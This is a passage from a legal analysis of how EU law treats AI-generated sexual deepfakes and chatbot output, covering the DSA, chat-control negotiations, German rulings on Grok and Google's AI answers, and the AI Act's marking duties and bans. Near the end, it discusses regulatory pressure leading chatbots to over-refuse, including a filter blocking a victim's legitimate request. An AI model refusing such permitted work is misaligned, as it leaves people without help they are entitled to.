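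Vergnolle still described the investigation as unfinished on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had apparently issued no preliminary findings on Grok. It had issued them in other risk cases, including the one covered in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The delay is not unusual. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam adverts. It fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but Rijo notes that the decision concerned transparency, not risk assessment.

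For Vergnolle, the case tests whether the EU needs new rules, such as the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect that same week, or should enforce its existing ones. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot act against the most clearly illegal content, it is unlikely to succeed against disinformation or addictive design. The argument is persuasive for child abuse images. But even when images are clearly illegal, the Commission may struggle to prove that X's measures were inadequate, because Article 35 does not specify what would be adequate.

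Users may be able to go to court themselves instead of waiting for the Commission to act. Taylor Wessing mentions a German class action that accuses X of facilitating the spread of deepfakes, among other things, and demands effective measures against disinformation. If courts accept that private parties can enforce Article 35, judges will have to decide which measures are effective, and the ban on general monitoring binds them too.

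### Small sites and the Agora Digital audit

The risk duties do not apply to small websites built to host sexual deepfakes. The German think tank Agora Digital considers this the DSA's main weakness. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), its researchers used Google to search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid pictures of women. They ran the searches between 26 and 30 September 2026 and did not download any images.

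They found 50 members whom such sites depicted or otherwise associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. The affected members came from nearly every political group. The results varied greatly in seriousness:

| What the search found | Members affected |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that were online at the time | 8 |
| A page about the member that linked to an AI generation tool | 22 |
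| An active page under the member's name, raw material or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content was gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result left over from a site that authorities had closed | 26 |

Some members appear in several rows. Shultz and colleagues summarise the result as one in six women members, but this figure counts everyone in the table. The eight members with live images are all women and make up roughly 3 per cent of the women in the Parliament. Some of the other entries may come from sites that used a politician's name only to attract visitors.

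The method could also miss cases, because it found only pages that Google had indexed under a member's name, on sites the researchers already knew. Politicians are unusual targets, so the figures are no guide to how often someone like the accountant becomes a victim.

Shultz and colleagues write that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, but they searched only sites known for this material, so their audit cannot show how much there is on X or Instagram. The Grok case suggests that a large platform can spread a great deal of it in a short time. The audit does establish that a substantial problem exists beyond the reach of Articles 34 and 35.

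Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for acting only after the harm is done, for relying on victims to find the images, and for reserving its strongest duties for the largest services. Neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. A deadline would help against the image forum, whose operator is known and replies to correspondence, but would do little against an anonymous operator abroad who ignores notices.

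To act against a site for sexual deepfakes, authorities have to identify its operator or cut the site off from the services it depends on. The ban on general monitoring isn't the obstacle, because the operator already knows what the site contains without a filter.

Search engines are one such service, and Google Search is large enough to have risk duties. Authorities seized the domain of a site called CFAKE in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members of the Parliament. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain that authorities have seized. This would easily fit the Court's test, since Google would only have to compare web addresses with a list, without judging any images.

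Their proposal for companies further up the supply chain is harder to assess. They want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to vet their customers, and they recommend liability for "failure to prevent" the harm, based on a British model. A payment provider wouldn't need to look at anyone's pictures to refuse customers who sell nudification apps, and a host could vet its customers in much the same way. But holding a host liable whenever it failed to prevent a deepfake would conflict with both the hosting exemption and Article 8.

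## Laws on scanning for child abuse and terrorist material

Making hosts liable for failing to prevent deepfakes would push them to search without ordering them to. By contrast, the European Commission proposed laws on terrorist propaganda in 2018 and child sexual abuse material in 2022 that would have let authorities order services to search for material nobody had reported. The Parliament and the Council removed that power from the first law, and by early December 2026 they had not agreed on the second.

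### Terrorist content

The *Terrorist Content Regulation* (2021) has applied since June 2022 to hosts that make users' content available to the public in the EU. It covers material that incites terrorist attacks, recruits for terrorist groups or explains how to make explosives for an attack, whether or not AI produced it. National authorities can order a host to remove an item within one hour.

Under Article 5, an authority can decide that a host is "exposed to terrorist content", for example because the host has received two or more final removal orders in the past 12 months. The host must then take specific measures to protect its service, such as hiring moderators, improving its reporting tools or installing software that finds such content. It must report on these measures within three months. If the authority considers them too weak, it can demand more, but the host still chooses the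 type of measure.

Under Article 5(8), such a demand creates no general duty to monitor or to seek signs of illegal activity, and it "shall not include an obligation to use automated tools". The Commission's 2018 draft had provided for proactive measures, including automated ones. One of its recitals would also have let authorities depart from the ban on general monitoring for overriding reasons of public security, but the legislature dropped this exception.

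The final wording of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation protects hosts better than the DSA's risk duties, because Article 35 DSA does not say that hosts cannot be required to use automated tools. This makes little practical difference to the largest companies. In November 2024 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, found TikTok, X and Instagram exposed to terrorist content, and all three already searched for it automatically. A small forum would gain more, since it could respond to such a finding by hiring two moderators and closing the section where the content had appeared.

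### Detection orders

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that critics call "chat control". Every hosting and messaging service would have to assess and reduce the risk that people would use it to abuse children. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The service would then have to scan for up to 24 months, or 12 for grooming, and report what it found to a new agency, the EU Centre. The Centre would discard obviously mistaken reports and pass the rest to the police.

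An order could target known material, new material or grooming. Known material consists of pictures and videos that someone has already verified as abuse, so software can find it by comparing files with a list of fingerprints. New material is in no database, so a classifier has to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Grooming means that an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, and software has to analyse conversations to detect it.

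EU criminal law treats realistic sexual images of children as child abuse material, even if the child never existed. But every AI-generated image is new at first, so a search limited to known material would rarely find a fake nude of a schoolgirl that a classmate had made with an app the day before. It would mainly catch old abuse pictures that people repost.

Searching for new material again raises the problem the Court of Justice identified in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. Someone independent of the service has already judged known files, but the service or its software has to decide whether a person in a new picture is under 18 and whether the picture is sexual or an ordinary beach photograph. It may also flag a picture that one teenager willingly sent another. Under the Court's test, an order to look for known images on a public site would probably count as specific. An order to look for new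 ones would be much harder to defend, although the legislature could try to justify it in a statute with strong safeguards.

### Figures on AI-generated abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child abuse material and asks hosts to remove it, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. About 65 per cent belonged to the most severe category under British law. The IWF counts only videos that its analysts have seen, judged illegal in Britain and recognised as AI-generated. The count therefore excludes videos in private messages, which the charity cannot search, and fakes good enough to pass as real. It also depends on how hard analysts look, though extra effort is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise.

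The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects companies' reports of suspected abuse, received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train its AI models. Those reports concern training data rather than images generated by AI.

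The European Parliament's *How the EU is fighting child sexual abuse online* gives a far larger total, 36.2 million reports in 2023, but it covers all suspected online abuse. None of these figures measures how many AI-generated images are in circulation, though the IWF's comes closest to showing a trend.

### Private and encrypted messages

The 2022 proposal provoked the strongest objections by covering private messages as well as public posts. In a joint opinion of July 2022, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, warned that the plan could in practice lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications. They considered the tools for detecting grooming and new abuse material too error-prone to justify such an intrusion, and wanted the legislature to drop the scanning of private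 messages for grooming.

The Council's legal service reached a similar conclusion in April 2023, in an opinion that later leaked. An order would cover everyone who used a service, including people with no connection to any crime. The Court of Justice had already restricted the blanket retention of data about who contacted whom and when, and scanning the messages themselves intrudes further. The lawyers saw a serious risk that the orders would violate the essence of the right to private life. They advised limiting scanning to people when there were reasonable grounds to link them to abuse.

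End-to-end encryption prevents a service from comparing messages with a list, because only the sender and the recipient can read them. The service could make the comparison only through client-side scanning, in which software checks a picture on the user's phone before encrypting it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers compared client-side scanning to bulk interception spread across every device. The same software could search for other content if someone changed the list. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

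Child-protection bodies reply that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy, as the IWF wrote in November 2025. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Its members can point out that a child in an abuse picture also has a right to private life, which every new copy violates. They can also point out that new pictures may be the only sign that someone is still abusing a child.

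This reply is strong for known images in unencrypted messages, where matching intrudes little. For new material and grooming, it shows that better detection is needed, but not that the tools are reliable. It also offers no way to scan encrypted messages without giving up the guarantee that only the sender and the recipient can see them.

### Two institutions, two kinds of scanning

The European Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It kept detection orders but wanted them to need a judge's approval, last a limited time and target particular users or groups. In the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, Javier Zarzalejos, the member leading the negotiations, called the orders a last resort.

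In November 2025 the member states removed compulsory scanning from the draft law. Panafrican News Agency's *EU reaches position on law protecting children from online abuse* reported that the Council kept other measures, including duties on companies to prevent abuse and powers to order removal, blocking and the delisting of search results. Companies could go on scanning voluntarily. According to dig.watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*, critics feared that if the law treated voluntary scanning as a way to reduce risk, platforms would scan more to protect themselves from liability.

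| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, late 2026 | Council, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory scanning | Yes, by order, across a service | Yes, against specific targets | Originally none; broader orders now under discussion |
| Voluntary scanning of all users | Replaced by orders | Opposes making it permanent | Wants it permanent |
| Material | Known, new and grooming | Known only | States divided |
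| Encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Provisionally excluded; express protection in dispute |

The ban on general monitoring restricts only compulsory scanning, so users who want protection from voluntary scanning need other laws. This makes the ban an awkward guide here, because voluntary scanning of everyone's messages affects far more people than a compulsory order against one suspect.

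### The temporary exception for voluntary scanning

For private messages, that other law is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications. Since 21 December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail, so their providers need an exception to scan messages. The EU created a temporary one in 2021 and extended it until 3 April 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily.

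The Commission proposed extending the exception again, to April 2028, but talks with the member states failed in mid-March 2026. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern and stressed how much criminal inquiries depended on such material, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The exception lapsed on 3 April.

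The Council then adopted its own text, which the Parliament considered on 9 July. More members voted to reject it than to keep it, 314 to 276, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The rejection failed because at second reading it needed an absolute majority, then 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted this on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. In the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), France objected that the wording of the exclusion was very broad and insisted that the temporary law was separate from the permanent one.

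The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), applies until 3 April 2028. Providers may look for known and new child abuse material and for grooming, but not in audio communications. They must use the least intrusive technology available and publish their error rates every year. A human must confirm any suspected new material or grooming before the provider reports it to the police. The regulation adopts the criminal-law definition of abuse material, so providers may also look for realistic AI-generated images. Recital 8 acknowledges that permanent "general and indiscriminate monitoring" of all users' communications interferes with their confidentiality.

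### The negotiations in December 2026

The sixth round of political talks on the permanent law, on 29 September, produced agreement only on the EU Centre. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of 2026, had suggested orders aimed at parts of a service or, where possible, at individual users, according to a Council document reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). Governments worried that companies would find less abuse if they could scan only individual suspects.

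By late November the two sides had hardened their positions. At least nine member states wanted voluntary scanning to cover known material, new material and grooming, while others wanted to limit it to known and new material, or to known material alone. The Parliament's negotiators insisted that scanning target individuals, require a judge's approval and cover only known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argued that any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). If the Parliament prevails on known material, privacy will be better protected, but scanning will miss most new AI-generated images.

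Encryption is also under negotiation again. By June, the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But an Irish proposal in a leaked document, which Reuter published on 2 December, would delete the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. The proposal might also combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders, which campaigners do not accept as a compromise. The next talks are due on 8 December, and if they fail, the temporary law will continue to apply.

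Negotiators have argued less about public content and have largely agreed that the EU Centre may itself search social networks and open cloud storage for known and new material. This does not conflict with the ban on general monitoring, because a public agency would do the searching. If the classmate had made an undressed image of a 15-year-old, the Centre might find it on the image forum before she did. The accountant is an adult, so the Centre would not be looking for the image of her.

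## Whether AI companies are intermediaries at all

The classmate used two services against the accountant, an app to make the picture and a forum to publish it. The forum stored a file he gave it, so it can at least argue that it is a host, whereas the app made the file. If the app's operator also counts as a host, it can invoke the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring. If the operator is not an intermediary, it has neither protection, but it also has none of the DSA's duties, such as handling notices.

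### Who provided the content?

The DSA defines hosting as the storage of "information provided by, and at the request of ...", meaning a user. AI services usually do store their output at the user's request, so that the user can return to their chats and pictures. The dispute is about who provided that output. The same question arises if a company claims to be a mere conduit or a cache, because those definitions also require information that a user provided. The Court of Justice has not yet applied these definitions to AI, so the answers for the following five cases are inferences.

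Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a local builder is reliable, and it answers that he has a conviction for fraud. The answer is most likely the company's own, because the user provided only a question and the author of any web page it repeated was not using the chatbot. The company can point out that none of its staff wrote or read the answer and that the software produced it automatically on request. Those facts may show neutrality, but neutrality concerns how a provider treats other people's information, so it cannot turn the company's own sentence into the user's. The company is an ordinary host for a letter that the user pastes into the same chat or a photograph that he uploads.

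The user contributes much more to an image made from a prompt. The classmate chose the victim, uploaded her photograph and asked for nudity. His guilt does not make the operator passive, however, because the app supplied the body, which is what makes the picture illegal. The operator could compare its app to photo-editing software, whose maker does not provide the pictures that people create with it, but in an ordinary editing program the classmate would have had to paint or paste the body himself. The comparison works better for light retouching, where most of the user's photograph survives, than for an app that exists to undress people.

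Some generators let users publish their results in a public gallery on the same service. If the classmate had posted the picture there instead of on the forum, he would still have chosen to publish it, so the law should arguably treat both sites alike. But treating them alike would mean that one click by a user turns the operator's own product into somebody else's content. The operator also has the prompt and the original photograph, so it can recognise a fake far more easily than the forum can.

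The best solution is to treat making the picture and publishing it as separate acts. The operator would be liable for making it but would count as a host when publishing it, so the accountant could send the operator a notice. The exemption would then give the operator little protection, because she could sue it for making the picture instead. Under *Coyote System*, the operator might lose the exemption anyway if the gallery ranked pictures to hold attention.

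On a social network with a built-in generator, either a user or the generator's own account can post the images. If a user posts a picture from Grok under his own name, X is in the same position as the gallery. If the Grok account posts the picture as a public reply, X's provider might argue that the account is just another user. That argument fails if the provider also runs Grok, because the hosting exemption does not cover users who act under the provider's authority or control. It would be stronger if an unrelated company ran the chatbot.

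The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so that others can run it on their own computers. The developer neither stores nor transmits what they generate, so it is not an intermediary for that output and cannot invoke Article 8, though it also has nothing to monitor. If the classmate had run such a model on his own laptop, no company would have seen the picture. The website that offers the model for download hosts the developer's file. A company that runs the model as a public service is in the same position as the chatbot company or the undressing app.

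The main argument for holding the developer responsible is that it decided what the model learned. The main argument against is that the developer does not know who uses the model or for what, and users can remove its safeguards. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which no party has full information. Developers know a model's weaknesses, while the firms that adapt it are closer to the harm but often less skilled. They propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge and control. The DSA has no such rule, since responsibility under it depends only on who stored or transmitted what.

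### What courts have decided

The clearest rulings on AI output so far come from German regional courts. On 6 August 2025 the Grok account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The reply included the claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its funds from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, and the operator offered no evidence. In an interim order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the operator from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for violations.

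The Hamburg judges did not accept that readers discount a statement because a machine wrote it, since Grok describes its statements as based on facts. They held that the operator had in any case adopted the statements by presenting them on its account. German courts developed the idea of adoption for other people's words, so the Hamburg court did not have to decide who had provided the statements. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the exchange was publicly visible on X. The adoption reasoning fits a private chat less well, because the operator does not present the chat to the public.

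In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that manages songwriters' rights. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs when users asked for them. The court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs because the company had trained and operated the models and the prompts were simple. The judgment was open to appeal when it was announced. Its reasoning would allow a different result if a user's prompt supplied the unlawful content, as the classmate's photograph did in part.

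A different chamber of the same court, LG München I (2026), dealt with Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing group together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that linked the group to subscription traps and invented phone calls. Google's autocomplete suggested this search when someone typed the group's name. The publishers argued that the AI had confused them with unrelated companies.

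Google replied that it only ran a search engine that displayed other people's information, and that it was liable only after someone had shown it an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 the court attributed the summaries to Google and prohibited most of the disputed statements. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that an AI search makes new statements of its own by evaluating and combining sources, and that the operator can check them against those sources. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the decision could apply to every AI answer engine if it stands. Google planned to appeal, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT.

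The regional court in Aachen followed Munich on 24 September 2026, in a case about Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers. A search for a doctor's name with the German word for a suspension from work produced a text that attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He complained to Google on the day he found out, but Google refused to act and also ignored a lawyer's warning letter. The court issued an interim injunction, reasoning that Google was responsible for the AI search's answers because it provided the service. It added that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

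These rulings are limited evidence against applying the hosting exemption to AI companies. The Hamburg, Aachen and AI Overviews cases were all requests for interim injunctions, and Article 6(4) DSA lets courts order even a genuine host to end an infringement. The Munich judges relied on this provision when they held that the DSA did not bar an injunction. In Aachen, Google also knew of the error and had refused to correct it, and a host that did so would lose its exemption. None of the three courts had to decide whether an AI company owes damages for a false answer that nobody has reported.

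The Court of Justice will soon rule on AI output for the first time, in a copyright case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its article about a planned dolphin aquarium on Lake Balaton more or less word for word, according to heise online's *AI training with protected works becomes a case for the ECJ*. Gemini can retrieve web pages while answering. Advocate General Szpunar, who also advised the Court in *Coyote System*, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

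According to the Advocate General, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. He considers the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. The Court described such measures in almost the same words in *YouTube and Cyando*, where the infringing files came from users.

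If the judges follow Szpunar, a provider will not automatically be responsible for everything its chatbot writes, as the Munich reasoning suggests it is. It could avoid liability by taking effective precautions, which in practice would include comparing answers with the articles retrieved. The judges have not yet ruled, and the case concerns copyright rather than the hosting exemption. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also cautions that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's effects.

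### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission had to classify an AI service under the DSA before the Court did. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web".

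OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT, fewer than Google Search but more than Bing, the only two search engines designated earlier. PPC Land notes that companies report these figures themselves and that the Commission does not vouch for how they count. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The Commission can investigate the functions behind the service and any related systems.

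The designation confirms that the DSA covers ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI had accepted in its transparency reports since 2024. It is less clear how far the DSA covers the rest of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are search users, only part of ChatGPT's audience, and that a chat need not involve a web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" under Article 34, as Grok may on X.

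The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* uses an election to illustrate the gap. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not yet published the text of its decision when the article appeared, so the exact boundary was unknown.

The designation does not settle whether OpenAI can use the hosting exemption. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but it grants exemptions only for mere conduit, caching and hosting, and does not assign search engines to any of the three. OpenAI therefore has a search engine's duties without a clear right to an exemption. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have helped OpenAI by implying that its answers are third-party content. The press release does not give this as a reason. A Commission source had told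 Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

The designation gives OpenAI an argument under Article 8 that it would otherwise lack. The article refers to "the information" that providers of intermediary services transmit or store, without adding that users must have provided it. OpenAI is now officially such a provider, and it transmits and stores its chatbot's answers. Read literally, Article 8 would protect those answers from compulsory checks. But a newspaper with a comment section also provides intermediary services, and nobody thinks that Article 8 excuses it from checking its own articles. A court would probably limit the ban to information that comes from others.

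Some scholars want the DSA to govern AI companies more fully. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that generative AI continues the development of search engines and social media, and that the DSA suits its effects on public debate better than the AI Act does. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam quoted in The Next Web, describes ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine, platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. The two views are compatible because the DSA sets out its exemptions and duties in separate chapters, so legislators could extend the duties to chatbots without treating every answer as content posted by someone else.

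### Limits on a duty to filter

If AI output is the company's own content, the ban does not prevent the EU or a Member State from requiring the company to check it before delivery, much as a manufacturer inspects its own products. Prompts are a harder case, because users write them and the service stores them. A rule that a generator must refuse certain requests probably falls outside the ban, since it governs how the company responds. But requiring the company to search users' stored chats for signs of crime looks like general monitoring, because the company is hosting what users wrote.

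The right to privacy limits both kinds of rule. An automatic refusal adds little intrusion, since the model has to process every word of the prompt anyway. The intrusion becomes serious if the company keeps flagged prompts, shows them to employees or sends them to the police, especially as people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The ePrivacy rules on private messages probably do not cover chatbot conversations, because they apply to communication between people. Users would have to rely on the GDPR and the Charter.

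Freedom of expression is a further limit. Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish civil liberties group in *EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, expects the DSA's risk duties to make OpenAI scan every question before it reaches the model and every answer before the user sees it. The worry is that OpenAI will choose cautious answers that are easy to defend to regulators. The DSA doesn't order such scanning, but its fines give OpenAI good reason to prefer refusals.

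The Charter requires filters to spare lawful content. The Court applied that requirement to uploads in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, and it should also apply to a statutory duty to filter AI output. A refusal does less harm than a deletion, because the user loses nothing he has made and can try another service. But he also has weaker remedies. The DSA's rights to a statement of reasons and to a complaint cover restrictions on content that users have provided, which does not include a picture that a generator refuses to make. If the accountant asked a chatbot to help her describe the fake nude in a notice to the forum, a crude filter might block the request, and she would probably have no right to an explanation.

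Whether a filtering duty is proportionate depends mostly on its target. A rule that generators must not undress people in uploaded photographs is narrow, because the app would only need to recognise that an upload shows a person and that the user wants nudity. If the rule had no exceptions, the app would not have to assess consent, and it would block few lawful uses. A duty to prevent all defamatory answers would be far broader, because software cannot reliably determine whether an accusation about a private person is true. Alexandersson cites critics who consider it technically impossible to guarantee that a model never generates harmful content.

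The German injunctions fall between these two duties. Google must keep a few false statements about the doctor out of its answers, even though its AI writes new text for each search. Google will probably need a permanent filter for his name and those claims, much as Facebook did after *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. It would be checking only its own answers, so it could hardly object that the order requires general monitoring.

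The accountant could seek a similar order against the app. The simplest way for the operator to comply would be to refuse to generate nudity from any uploaded photograph, so that it would not have to recognise her face. But she would first have to find out which app made the picture, and the classmate may be the only person who knows.

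## What the AI Act asks of AI companies

The operator of the undressing app has duties under the AI Act even if the accountant never learns the operator's name. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It works roughly like EU law on toys or machinery, so it mainly regulates the companies that supply AI systems, and authorities can act before a system has harmed anyone. Two articles matter most for synthetic content. Article 50 has required marks and labels since 2 August 2026. Article 5 lists forbidden practices and, since 2 December 2026, has also covered systems that produce child abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

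### How the Act fits the ban on general monitoring

Under Article 2(5), whose wording the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the AI Act "shall not affect" the provisions on intermediaries' liability in Chapter II of the DSA. That chapter contains the hosting exemption and Article 8. Article 2(5) covers Article 8 even though Article 8 limits what authorities may order and is arguably not strictly a rule on liability, because the DSA places it in a chapter entitled "Liability of providers of intermediary services" and no article of the AI Act sets it aside. An authority therefore cannot use the AI Act to make the image forum search its users' uploads.

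Article 2(5) preserves only the protection that a company already has, which probably does not extend to pictures that its own generator makes.

According to *Recital 136*, the duties to mark and disclose synthetic content are also particularly relevant to implementing the DSA, because they help the very largest platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the risks of such content. The idea is that AI companies make synthetic content recognisable so that platforms can identify it. The recital mentions elections and disinformation but not sexual images. It also confirms that labelling content does not change a host's duty to process notices or the assessment of whether the content is illegal.

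### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for a fee. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for more than purely personal activity.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Paragraph 3 requires deployers to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. Neither rule has much to do with content on platforms.

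Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty does not apply if the system only assists with standard editing, if it does not substantially alter what the user put in, or if a law authorises its use against crime.

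Paragraph 4 requires deployers who publish a deepfake to tell people that AI generated or manipulated it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty applies to uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

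Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and must reach people no later than when they first encounter the content. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The legislature granted one extension, which gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The extension did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes. Nobody has to mark or label pictures and videos made before August.

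### The Commission's guidelines and the marking code

The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties in Article 50 began. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the authorities are likely to apply the article.

In the Commission's view, a provider that uses an invisible mark must also give people a way to detect it. The detector should return an answer that a person can read and should ideally run on the user's device, using a publicly available standard. A provider may use its own detector only until such standards exist. Providers need not mark source code, very short text such as captions, or output that only machines will read.

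Standard editing includes removing red-eye or blurring a face, but not altering a body shape or replacing a face. The app that undressed the accountant therefore had to mark its output. But the mark would not identify the classmate, because the Commission wants providers to record that AI made a file without processing information about who made it.

Article 3(60) of the Act requires a deepfake to resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The Commission's guidelines extend this to anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic advert with an invented woman can qualify. This helps consumers, who are misled just as easily by an invented woman as by a real one, but it stretches the word "existing", and a court could refuse to follow the guidelines.

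In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act's text strictly for private users. It says the labelling duty does not cover individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The result is awkward, because an advertising agency that clones a celebrity's face has to disclose it, while a classmate who shares a deepfake in a personal capacity does not. Any liability he faces comes from other laws.

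The European Commission published the final text of the marking code, which is meant to help companies comply, on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary and sets out practical steps for providers and deployers (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Under the guidelines, authorities supervising a signatory will focus on whether it follows the code, and they may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign should compare their own measures with the code's and can expect more requests for information. A signatory may opt out of parts of the code but then loses these advantages for those parts.

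Signing a code of practice under the Act does not create a presumption that a company has met its obligations. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day still expects the code to become an important reference point. This seems right, since even a company that rejects the code has to explain how its own approach compares with it.

### Platforms do not have to look for marks

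Nothing in Article 50, the guidelines or the code requires a platform to look for marks. The Commission writes that hosts, online platforms and broadcasters that only distribute other people's synthetic content are not deployers and have no responsibility under the Act for that content. It strongly encourages them to preserve marks and to help people detect AI-generated material. The forum could ignore this advice and even delete the marks when it compresses uploads.

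A platform has duties under Article 50 when it also acts as a provider or deployer of an AI system. If it offers its own image generator, it may be a provider and have to mark the output. If its marketing department makes an advert with a deepfake, it is a deployer and has to label the deepfake. A platform may also offer a labelling tool, which professional users can rely on to disclose their deepfakes there, but they remain responsible for the disclosure.

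The pressure to read marks comes from the DSA instead, and it falls only on very large platforms and search engines. The Commission notes that marks can help these services meet their risk duties. Once most generators mark their output, the services will find it hard to justify ignoring marks they could easily read.

### The new bans in Article 5

Labels do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5. The bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content.

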